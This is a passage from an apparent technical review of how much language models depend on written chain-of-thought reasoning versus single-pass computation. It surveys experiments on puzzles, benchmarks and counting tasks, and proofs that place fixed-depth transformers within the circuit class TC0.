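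Experiments on combining skills mostly support the idea that RL can extend what a model does. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69.4% accuracy on three-part problems after RL on problems with two linked parts, compared with 40.3% after RL on ordinary problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to handle more numbers than they had trained on and to find solutions with unfamiliar structures. They learned solutions that divide evenly into separate parts before those that form a long dependent chain, so serial structure remained hard even with written reasoning.

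But *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL improved a model's ability to combine skills only if its earlier training had included some two-part problems. Without them, RL gave no improvement, even though the model had each separate skill.

The evidence suggests that RL builds mostly on skills the model learned in earlier training. This doesn't show that those skills operate in a single pass, because the base models in these experiments also wrote out their reasoning. Yue and colleagues found that the base model's successful responses to the hardest problems tended to be long and often reflected on earlier steps. Their result concerns when a model learns to write useful chains of thought, not whether it needs them. It doesn't support the view that most ability comes from parallel computation or the view that models rely on pattern-matching.

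### Imitation on familiar ground

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that a chain of thought helps only when a problem resembles those in the training data. Few outsiders know what commercial models were trained on, so they trained small models from scratch on artificial puzzles. Each puzzle applied two rules to a string of letters. One rule moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. The models wrote out their intermediate work before giving the answer.

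| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Fully correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Letter–letter | Letter–letter | 100% |
| Letter–letter, letter–position, position–letter | Position–position | 0.01% |
| Letter–letter | Letter–position | 0% |
| Letter–letter | Position–position | 0% |

The errors suggest that the models were following familiar patterns. In one test, a model had to apply the position rule twice after seeing only the other three combinations of rules. Its written reasoning was always correct, but its final answer was almost always wrong. In another test, a model had learned to apply the two different rules in one order and had to apply them in the reverse order. Its reasoning was always wrong, but its answer was always right because the rules give the same result in either order. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters,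 which they tried to lengthen or shorten to four.

The last two rows of the table are weak evidence because those models were never trained on the position rule, so they presumably could not have learned what it did. The second row is a fairer test, since that model had used the position rule both first and second, though never twice in the same puzzle. But its training data had only three combinations, so it could solve every training puzzle by learning each combination separately, and training did little to favor a general method. The model also learned the new combination quickly once examples of it were added, even though they made up only about 0.015% of the data.

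Zhao and colleagues support their argument with a theorem. With high probability,

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected error on the test, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the error on the $n$ training examples, $B$ is the largest possible error, $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails, and $\Delta$ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem sets an upper limit on error, so it allows a model to do badly on unfamiliar problems but doesn't imply that it will. Once $\Delta$ reaches one half, the limit is at least $B$ and excludes no possible error.

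The experiments therefore show that training on narrow data can produce imitation. Zhao and colleagues saw similar trends when they trained two larger models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B, further on the puzzles. They acknowledge that they can't measure how much a question differs from a commercial model's training data. That makes the claim hard to test on such models, because one can always attribute a success to similar training data.

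### The collapse on puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested commercial and open reasoning models on four puzzles with adjustable difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, or 255 for eight disks. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is present.

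A team from Apple compared the same models with and without long reasoning. On easy puzzles, the models did as well or better without it. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty, but on hard ones accuracy fell to almost zero either way. As the puzzles neared that level of difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less, although most had plenty of their token allowance left. Putting the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt made little difference. The team concluded that these models had failed to develop general methods for solving problems.

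Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. Some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross safely in a boat that holds three. Tower of Hanoi solutions also get so long that, at about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. Some models wrote that they were cutting their answers short to save space. When Lawsen asked instead for a program to print the 15-disk solution, several models nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran few trials.

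Shojaee and colleagues later removed the impossible puzzles and the longest Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but kept their main conclusion. Most models had already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. In the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, the first mistake typically came at around move 40, long before the model ran out of output space. Lawsen's program test doesn't show that models can carry out the moves, because the program is a standard textbook example that a model could simply recall.

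Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Tower of Hanoi, the model began to fail at around eight disks, even though they asked for only a few moves at a time so that it never had to write a long answer. With solvable River Crossing puzzles, it reliably handled 100 pairs when the boat held four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. So the impossible puzzles explain some of the original failures, but output limits don't fully explain the others.

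The remaining failures may come from unreliable execution rather than the lack of a method. A model that makes each move correctly 99% of the time will complete all 255 moves in only 8% of attempts, compared with 77% for a model that is correct 99.9% of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, because one model sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes that limited attention capacity causes the errors in long chains, and contrasts this with an account by Wu and colleagues (2026) in which errors build up at a rate that depends on each step's difficulty.

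Familiarity with a puzzle probably matters as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in its training data. This is some evidence of pattern-matching in written reasoning, but not that the models had a better method available inside a single pass, since the accuracy of the versions without long reasoning also collapsed, and on easier puzzles.

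### New proofs and old failures

A model can use written reasoning to correct its mistakes, as well as to imitate a finished solution. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on six tests. On tasks where step-by-step calculation helps, the reasoning models were two to three times as likely to reach the right answer after making a detectable error. On LogiQA2, which the paper classes as pattern-matching, the ordinary models recovered from such errors more often and scored higher overall.

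The models in the two 2025 papers are now old, and AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics. One of these results is in OpenAI's preprint *Finite time blowup for Navier-Stokes* (2026), which the current version of *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) cites. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and "blowup" means that a solution starts smooth but becomes infinite after a finite time.

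A model that writes a new proof can't have copied it, so such proofs rule out the strongest version of the imitation claim, in which written reasoning can only reproduce solutions from the training data. The proofs are consistent with a weaker version, in which models combine familiar techniques in new ways, but human mathematicians do that too, and it gives no reason to expect models to fail on new problems. We can't determine from the proofs how much of the work happened in the written steps, because a model may do a lot of computation in the forward passes that produce each line.

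The proofs are also compatible with the failures on puzzles. A mathematician needs only one correct proof, however many attempts it takes, while the puzzle tests measured how often a model got every move right. A model could find a new proof on its thousandth attempt and still fail most of its attempts at the Tower of Hanoi.

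## The case that the answer depends on the task

Other researchers hold that written steps matter a great deal for some tasks and very little for others. A model that has to answer immediately will usually fail at a long series of calculations, but it may recall a fact or judge a sentence just as well as one that writes out its reasoning first. The main evidence comes from running the same models on many kinds of task, with and without written reasoning.

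### Which tasks benefit

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 4,642 papers from three conferences held that year and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with prompts for a direct answer. Across the 1,218 comparisons in those papers, chain-of-thought prompts raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbol-manipulation tasks, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

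They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. Written steps raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The steps made little or no difference on questions about common sense, word meaning and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

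Sprague and colleagues found some gains outside maths and logic. Performance improved significantly in 59 of 182 combinations of model and non-mathematical dataset, though 26 of the 59 were on MMLU and a harder version of it. Ten of the 14 models also improved on StrategyQA, a set of questions written to reward breaking them into parts.

"To CoT or not to CoT?" defines a problem as symbolic if it has a natural and widely accepted translation into a formal system. The sum 12 × 4 qualifies, but a question about where on a river you could catch water in a cup does not. A symbolic problem need not take many serial steps, since 12 × 4 is a single operation. Questions in the MuSiQue dataset do require linking several facts, yet writing out the steps did not improve overall performance on them.

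Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. They had models turn a maths problem into a short Python program, then either state the result at once, work through the program in writing, or have a computer run it. Having the program accounted for only a small part of the gain. Models usually had to work through it in writing to do well, and running it on a computer worked better still. LaMDA seemed to struggle with turning the words of the ping-pong problem into the right calculation, whereas the models of 2024 apparently struggled more with doing the calculation.

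Results from newer models complicate the finding about factual questions. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) tested three models with reasoning switched on and off, using questions that mostly required a single fact. With reasoning on, the models found the correct answer to more questions, and the gap often widened as they were allowed more attempts, up to 100. Complex questions didn't gain more than simple ones, although the dataset contained few complex ones. The models mostly listed related facts and possible answers, and rarely wrote derivations. So the number of dependent steps in a question is at best an incomplete guide to whether written reasoning will help.

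### Sorting benchmarks by serial depth

Kurtulush tried to explain the difference between tasks by serial depth. The study covers five standard benchmarks and three open models. The models' training encourages them to write out steps even though they are not reasoning models, so Kurtulush capped direct answers at 32 tokens on most benchmarks, 64 on MATH and 256 on HumanEval, where the answer is a short program. With written reasoning, the models could use up to 2,048 tokens. The table shows how many points written reasoning added.

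| Benchmark | Assumed serial depth | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | High | +68.0 | +59.9 | +53.9 |
| MATH | High | +67.5 | +58.6 | +55.4 |
| HumanEval | Medium | −28.7 | +9.1 | +23.2 |
| MMLU | Low | +4.6 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | Low | 0.0 | +3.3 | +0.8 |

The assumed depths come from complexity theory. Kurtulush assigned the maths benchmarks to a class of problems thought to need long serial computation; MMLU and ARC to TC0, the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve; and HumanEval to a class in between.

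These labels are hard to justify because the theory concerns problems that keep growing, not a fixed set of questions. The serial scaling hypothesis is hard to apply to GSM8K for the same reason. Kurtulush presents the labels as rough, and had another language model check them by classifying 964 of the questions. Agreement between the labels and the model's classifications was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, against a target of 0.7 set in advance. They matched on 96% of GSM8K questions but only 1.5% of ARC questions and 4.3% of HumanEval questions.

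Kurtulush argues that the depth levels hold despite this disagreement. That seems right for ARC, which the second model mostly classified as another type of shallow problem, but wrong for HumanEval, which it mostly put in the same category as the maths. Kurtulush also couldn't measure the depth of individual MMLU and ARC questions, and so treated them all as having one step. The comparison between benchmarks is therefore effectively between maths and multiple-choice exams, which differ in many ways besides depth. For example, Kurtulush acknowledges that the models may have seen many of the exam questions during training.

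Comparing questions within one benchmark avoids most of these problems. Kurtulush grouped the GSM8K questions by the number of calculations in their worked solutions. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-32B:

| Calculations | Questions | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1% | 92.9% |

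When it answered directly, the model did about equally well on problems needing one, two or three calculations but much worse on those needing four or more, as one would expect if a single pass has room for only a few dependent steps. Memorised answers don't explain the gap, since writing out the steps helped about as much on versions of the problems with new names and numbers.

But written reasoning also added 44 points on problems that need only one calculation, which a network with 64 layers should have enough depth to do in a single pass. Some of the benefit must come from something other than added depth, such as help in understanding the question, unless the worked solutions leave out steps that the model needs.

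### Many items or many dependent steps

A task can become harder to do in one pass without becoming more serial. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models count records scattered through texts of different lengths. They compared direct answers with written reasoning in 12 sets of models. In short texts, the median accuracy of direct answers was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. Written reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, averaged over all counts and text lengths.

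Counting suits parallel computation, because a network can add up the records in pairs. Shan and colleagues suggest that noise caused the difficulty. When Qwen3-8B answered directly, it attended to all the records at once, and its internal vectors represented the running count imprecisely. When it listed the records in writing, it attended mainly to one at a time. A simple classifier could then identify the running count from the vectors 98% of the time, compared with 46% without the list.

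A study of Jev, a commercial model that chooses among given options in one forward pass, also suggests that the answer depends on the task. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted 738 realistic questions by how many tokens of reasoning another model, Qwen3.8-27B, needed to answer them. Jev correctly answered 99% of the questions that took Qwen fewer than 250 tokens and 50% of those that took it more than 4,000. Yang and colleagues conclude that Jev can't make decisions that a language model can make only by writing out steps.

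Their more controlled test suggests that some of the failures occurred because similar records confused the model. They gave Jev a log of people joining and leaving projects and asked which projects one person now belonged to. After 16 changes to that person's projects, Jev was right 61% of the time. When they removed everyone else's entries, it was right every time, so it could combine 16 changes in one pass. (The task isn't very serial, since only the latest entry about each project matters.) Accuracy was almost as high when they replaced the other people's entries with ordinary essay text, so neither the number of changes nor the length of the log explains the errors.

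These results support the claim that the value of written steps depends on the task, but weaken the claim that it depends only on serial depth. Writing out steps also lets a model handle items one at a time when it would otherwise mix them up.

### Tasks on which written reasoning lowers accuracy

Psychologists have found tasks that people do worse when they put their thinking into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, adapted six of them for language models. In one, a model had to sort ten vehicles into two groups, learning after each guess whether it was right. It repeated the list until it got all ten right in one round, up to a maximum of 15 rounds.

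One feature of the vehicles matched the correct group 80% of the time, and three others were irrelevant. Each vehicle also had its own colour, and the prompt contained all the earlier answers. A model could therefore follow the 80% rule and keep getting the exceptions wrong, or it could use a vehicle's colour to look up the earlier answer for it.

GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 rounds when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned in writing first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 2.3 to 6.4, and Claude 3 Opus from 2.4 to 5.5. With written reasoning, GPT-4o stopped improving after four or five rounds at about eight correct out of ten, the score the 80% rule would give. Writing seems to have led the model to look for a general rule when it only needed to look up the answers.

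Written reasoning also lowered scores on recognising faces (GPT-4o fell from 64% to 51%) and on judging whether strings of letters followed an unstated grammar (94% to about 63%). Faces and statistical patterns are hard to describe, so the text may leave out information the task requires.

On the other three tasks, written steps mostly didn't hurt models the way deliberation hurts people. They raised GPT-4o's score by more than 40 points on two sets of questions about spotting logical contradictions, made no significant difference on a puzzle about tilting cups, and helped most models choose between apartments. Liu, Geng and colleagues attribute this to differences between people and models. For example, people struggle to remember dozens of facts about apartments, while a model has them all in its prompt. They acknowledge that their changes to the tasks could also explain the results.

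Other evidence that reasoning hurts performance is harder to interpret. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, asked models to infer the hidden rules of games from records of play. On one unusual chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%. But two of the four reasoning models had only 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own.

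Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* that reasoning models tend to accept arguments that are valid in formal logic but sound absurd. One such argument is that because 2 + 2 is not 5, if it were 5, a blue car would be parked outside. Ordinary models often came closer to everyday judgement when they wrote out their reasoning. Since both kinds of model reasoned in writing, the difference probably comes from their training.

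Step-by-step reasoning seems to rarely lower accuracy on ordinary questions. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) reports little evidence that it makes Qwen3 models less accurate on easy questions. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that longer reasoning lowered accuracy on tasks designed to expose this problem, but not on standard arithmetic tests. *SyntaxBench* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B did better without reasoning in one setting on simple operations on letters, while reasoning made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B.

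Scoring errors can also make written reasoning look harmful. An early draft of Kurtulush's paper reported that written reasoning greatly lowered scores on MMLU and ARC. The scoring program took the first standalone letter from A to D as the answer, so it recorded an A whenever a model discussed the options in order. After Kurtulush corrected this, those drops disappeared. The large drop for Qwen-2.5-7B on HumanEval remained after the corrections, and Kurtulush does not explain it.

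### What should follow if the task decides

If serial depth is what matters, the benefit of written steps should rise with the number of dependent steps in a problem. But it can't rise forever, because each written step may go wrong, and even rare errors add up over a long chain. Written reasoning should therefore help most on problems that are too long for one pass but short enough to complete reliably in writing. This matches Shojaee and colleagues' results on puzzles, where reasoning helped at medium difficulty, and models with and without reasoning both failed on the hardest puzzles.

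The benefit of written reasoning on a given problem should also shrink as models become more capable in a single pass. From the 7-billion- to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.1% to 39.9% for direct answers. With written reasoning, it had little room to improve and rose from 91.1% to 93.8%, so the benefit fell from 68 points to 54. Gekhman and colleagues likewise found that reasoning helped weaker models more with factual recall.

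On tasks where small models can't yet write useful steps, written reasoning helps larger models more. It raised the larger Qwen model's score on HumanEval and lowered the smaller one's, and on GSM8K it helped only the larger versions of PaLM. So the benefit may grow with model size at first, then shrink once the model can solve the problem in a single pass.

A declining benefit from prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning is weaker evidence. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that these prompts helped ordinary models modestly and reasoning models hardly at all. But reasoning models write out steps anyway, and *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) attributes the shrinking gains of ordinary models to the same behavior. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*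 (2026) argues that unprompted reasoning also changes which models appear to benefit. A fair test has to prevent the model from writing steps before it answers.

### Where the three views part

The three views lead to different expectations on five points. A person could combine answers from different columns without contradiction. For example, they could accept that depth is a strict limit but think that few practical tasks reach it.

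| Question | If written steps do the work | If most ability lies in the single pass | If it depends on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a fixed number of layers limit models in practice? | Yes, on most hard problems | Rarely, because parallel methods usually suffice | Yes, on long chains of dependent steps |
| How well do models do without written reasoning? | Poorly on hard problems, even as they grow | Well on many hard problems | Well on recall and judgement, badly on long calculations |
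| Why do extra tokens help? | They carry results that later steps need | They help the model use what it has already learned or computed | For different reasons on different tasks |
| Does the answer depend on what the model wrote? | Usually | Often not | Mainly when the task is too much for one pass |
| What if a network can take more serial steps internally? | It can do without much of its written reasoning | Little changes | It needs less text for long calculations, with little change elsewhere |

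## What a fixed number of layers cannot compute

Theorists have proved many results about what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute with and without written steps, and these results support the view that some problems require the steps. But most of the results apply as inputs grow without limit, and a single pass may still solve the same problems at the sizes people use.

### Circuits and classes of problems

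The proofs compare transformers with circuits, the same networks of logic gates that appear in the serial scaling hypothesis. Each gate takes some bits (0s and 1s) and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its single input. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other's results can run at the same time, so a circuit's running time depends on its depth, not its size.

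Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists describe a whole problem with a circuit for every input length $n$ and study how the circuits grow with $n$. The number of gates may grow no faster than a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$. The classes differ in how deep the circuits may be and which gates they may use.

| Class | Depth as inputs grow | Gates | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
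| AC0 | Fixed | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | Adding two numbers |
| TC0 | Fixed | The same, plus majority gates | Parity; multiplying two numbers |
| NC1 | Proportional to log $n$ | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs | Evaluating a true/false formula |
| P | No separate limit | Any of these | Evaluating any given circuit |

P is better known as the class of problems that an ordinary computer program can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. Each class contains the ones above it. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note that TC0 is provably larger than AC0, but nobody knows whether P is larger than TC0. Most computer scientists believe that both NC1 and P contain problems outside TC0.

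### Why a single pass falls within TC0

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that in one forward pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. They assumed that the vector at each position uses a number of bits proportional to log $n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. This is enough to record a position in the text, since 20 bits can distinguish a million positions.

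The proof turns the transformer into a circuit, one operation at a time:

1. A string of $c \log_2 n$ bits has only $n^c$ possible values. A circuit can therefore include a gate that recognises each value, and further gates that produce the right output for it. This look-up table has a depth of 3, whatever function it computes.
2. One such table turns each token and its position into the starting vector.
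3. In the attention part of a layer, the relevance of one position to another depends on two short vectors, so another table can compute it. The circuit does this for all pairs of positions at once.
4. The network adds up the relevance scores so that it can turn them into proportions. Majority gates make it possible to add $n$ short numbers in a fixed depth, which we can call $a$.
5. A table multiplies each vector by its proportion, and the circuit adds up the results, again in depth $a$.
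6. The feedforward part works on one position at a time, so a last table can compute it.

Each layer contains three tables and two sums, which gives it a depth of $9 + 2a$. A transformer with $L$ layers becomes a circuit of depth

$$3 + L(9 + 2a)$$

For 48 layers, the circuit's depth is $435 + 96a$ regardless of prompt length. The number of gates grows only as a power of $n$, so the circuit meets the definition of TC0.

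Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, proved that the limit still holds when the number of bits of precision grows as a power of $n$. Lower precision makes the limit stricter. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* proves that a network that stores every number in a fixed number of bits and rounds after each addition can solve only problems in AC0. Such a network can't count accurately in long enough strings, so it can't determine parity for strings of every length.

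If NC1 is larger than TC0, a single pass can't evaluate true/false formulas of every length. A short formula of this kind is (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1), which is true because its second half is true. Chiang points out that a transformer can check that the brackets in such a formula match, but that deciding whether the formula is true is as hard as any problem in NC1.

Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that these limits come from parallelism, the same property that makes transformers fast to train. Any equally parallel design would probably have similar limits. They also stress that the limits concern exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, and that a transformer may easily solve the same problems on short inputs.

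### What written steps add

How much written steps help depends on how their number grows with the length of the input. The main results for a fixed number of layers are these:

| Written steps for an input of length $n$ | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log $n$ | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to $n$ | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, and possibly more |
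| Up to a fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

A logarithmic number of steps adds so little because there are few different texts of that length. Ten choices between two tokens can produce only 1,024 texts. A circuit can check every possible text in parallel, find the one the transformer would have written, and output the resulting answer. A larger vocabulary allows more texts, but their number still grows only as a power of $n$. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* gives this argument, which improves on an earlier result. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) had shown only that problems solvable in a logarithmic number of steps lie within a somewhat larger class.

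Most of the results for longer chains come from the 2023 paper. A transformer that writes one token per input symbol can record a machine's current state and update it with each symbol. For an input of $n$ symbols, an ordinary computer can solve any problem that a transformer can solve with that many tokens, in time roughly proportional to $n^2$.

With more tokens, the transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token records one step of the machine. To read the tape, the transformer adds up the recorded moves to find the machine's current position, attends to the last earlier step at that position, and retrieves the symbol written there. A polynomial number of tokens is therefore enough to solve any problem in P. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that so many forward passes would probably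 be impractical with a large model.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* shows that a transformer can simulate a circuit by evaluating one gate per token. For each gate, the transformer retrieves the inputs through attention, computes the output and writes it down, so a circuit with $T$ gates takes about $T$ tokens. The circuit can have any depth because each written result is fed back in at the first layer.

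*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that, for chains at least as long as the input, slightly longer chains always make more problems solvable. For example, some problems with inputs of length $n$ can be solved with about $n^{1.01}$ written steps but not with about $n$. The proof relies on a theorem from the 1960s that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. It shows that such problems exist, but not whether any of them matter in practice.

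In all these constructions, the theorists choose the network's weights by hand and use an idealised form of attention, so training may not find anything similar.

### Composing 1,024 permutations

A permutation is a way of rearranging objects. Suppose five cups stand in the order ABCDE. One instruction swaps the first two cups, and another moves the first cup to the end. If we swap first, we get BACDE and then ACDEB. In the other order, we get BCDEA and then CBDEA. Because the order of the instructions matters, we can't work out the final arrangement just by counting how often each one occurs, as we could for parity.

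Now suppose there are 1,024 such instructions and we want to know the final arrangement. The obvious method is to combine the first two instructions, then combine the result with the third, and so on. This takes 1,023 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before.

But we can combine any two neighbouring instructions into one rearrangement without knowing how the cups stood beforehand. A network can therefore combine instructions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, all at the same time. The first round leaves 512 rearrangements, the second leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one. This method still makes 1,023 combinations, but its serial depth is only 10.

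The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, and 2,048 permutations need 11 rounds. The computer scientist David Barrington proved in 1986 that every problem in NC1 can be rewritten as a list of permutations of five objects to compose. So if a transformer with a fixed number of layers could compose lists of every length in one pass, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

At a given length, though, the number of layers needed is modest. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, describe a transformer that carries out the pairwise method on $n$ items with

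$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 1,024 permutations this comes to 45 layers. A 48-layer model therefore has enough depth to compose them all in a single pass. One more permutation would require an eleventh round and 49 layers, so this method would no longer fit. A model with 80 layers could handle 262,144 permutations. (The paper gives about 440,000, because it doesn't round up the number of rounds.)

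The theorem about TC0 implies that, for any given network, some inputs are too long to solve in a single pass, but these may be longer than any a user is likely to try.

### Adding depth, width or written steps

The 2025 paper also shows how extra depth helps with graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether there is a route from one given place to another along a network of one-way roads. Computer scientists think this problem, too, lies outside TC0.

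The network can find routes faster than by following the roads one at a time. It first records which pairs of places have a direct road between them. In each later round, it marks a route from A to C if it has already found routes from A to B and from B to C for some place B. Each round doubles the maximum length of the routes it can find, from one road to two, then four, then eight. Seven rounds are enough for 128 places, because a shortest route between any two of them uses at most 127 roads.

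This takes $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers for $n$ places, so 32 layers are enough for 128 places and 80 layers for about 2.1 billion. The second figure is not realistic, because in this problem the amount of parallel work would become an obstacle long before the number of layers did. The network has to consider every combination of A, B and C at once, which takes $n^3$ filler tokens (tokens without useful content that give it more positions to compute in). That is about 2 million for 128 places and about $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion. Some of the attention also has to look ahead to later positions, which ordinary language models can't do.

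Widening a network is a much less efficient way to compensate for missing depth. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0 even if its width grows as a power of $n$. So if TC0 is smaller than NC1, the transformer's width would have to grow faster than any power of $n$ to compose sequences of permutations of every length.

They tested this by training transformers on 100 million lists of permutations of five objects, with up to 1,024 in a list. For each network, they found the longest list on which it was still at least 95% accurate. In one series the networks had between 6 and 24 layers, and in the other they had 6 layers and vectors of between 128 and 1,024 numbers. For $d$ layers, vectors of $w$ numbers and lists of length $n$, the results closely followed these lines:

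$$d = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8 \qquad\qquad n = 7.2\log_2 w - 41.7$$

Doubling the length of the list required about 5 more layers, close to the 4 in the theoretical construction. Doubling the width added only about 7 permutations to the list. The table compares how much depth alone or width alone would have to increase to reach 1,024 permutations.

| What the developer or user adds | Requirement for 1,024 permutations |
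|---|---|
| Layers | 45 in the theoretical construction, or about 32 if the trend in training continues |
| Width, with six layers | About $2^{148}$ numbers in each vector, if the trend continues |
| Written steps | 1,023 running results |

The estimates for trained networks extend beyond the sizes that Merrill and Sabharwal tested, and the estimate for width extends far beyond them. Still, it is clear enough that adding depth is the most efficient way to solve this problem. An ordinary model's depth is fixed when it is built, but the model can write more steps whenever it needs them.

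A model that can't solve a problem in one pass may not have to write out every step, because each pass can cover several steps. By the formula above, composing 64 permutations takes 29 layers, so a 32-layer model could in principle split the list into 16 blocks of 64, write down one result per block, and combine those results in a last pass. It would write 17 results, including the answer, instead of 1,023.

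### Shortcuts that training finds

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies whether training can find such methods. An automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads symbols one at a time. Its current state and the symbol it reads determine its next state. A shortcut is a solution in which the transformer tracks the states correctly with far fewer layers than there are symbols.

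"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that a transformer can simulate any automaton with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the input length, because it can combine the effects of symbols in pairs. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough. A single layer can compute parity by using attention to count the 1s and its feedforward part to determine whether the count is odd. Two layers can track a piece that moves left or right on a line of squares and stops at the ends. But for some automata, including one that tracks permutations of five objects, no fixed number of layers is enough for every input length unless the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 are equal.

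In experiments, transformers with up to 16 layers learned to track 19 automata on strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, including the one for permutations of five objects, the best network got more than 99% right on new strings. The networks were trained on at most a million strings, a negligible share of those possible, so they can't have memorised the answers.

These solutions worked well only on strings like those in training. For parity, the networks had trained on strings in which about half the digits were 1s. Their accuracy fell when the proportion changed, and fell sharply on longer strings. Liu, Ash and colleagues suggest that the networks counted the 1s and then relied on what they had learned for each particular count, so they did poorly on counts that were rare in training. A recurrent network, which updates its state after each symbol, made no mistakes in these tests,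 and neither did a transformer that had learned to write down each state and attend mainly to recent positions.

A parallel method can thus be exact in theory even if the version a network learns is partly pattern-matching. The network in the parity experiment apparently learned the right method (count, then check whether the count is odd), but learned the second step only for familiar numbers.

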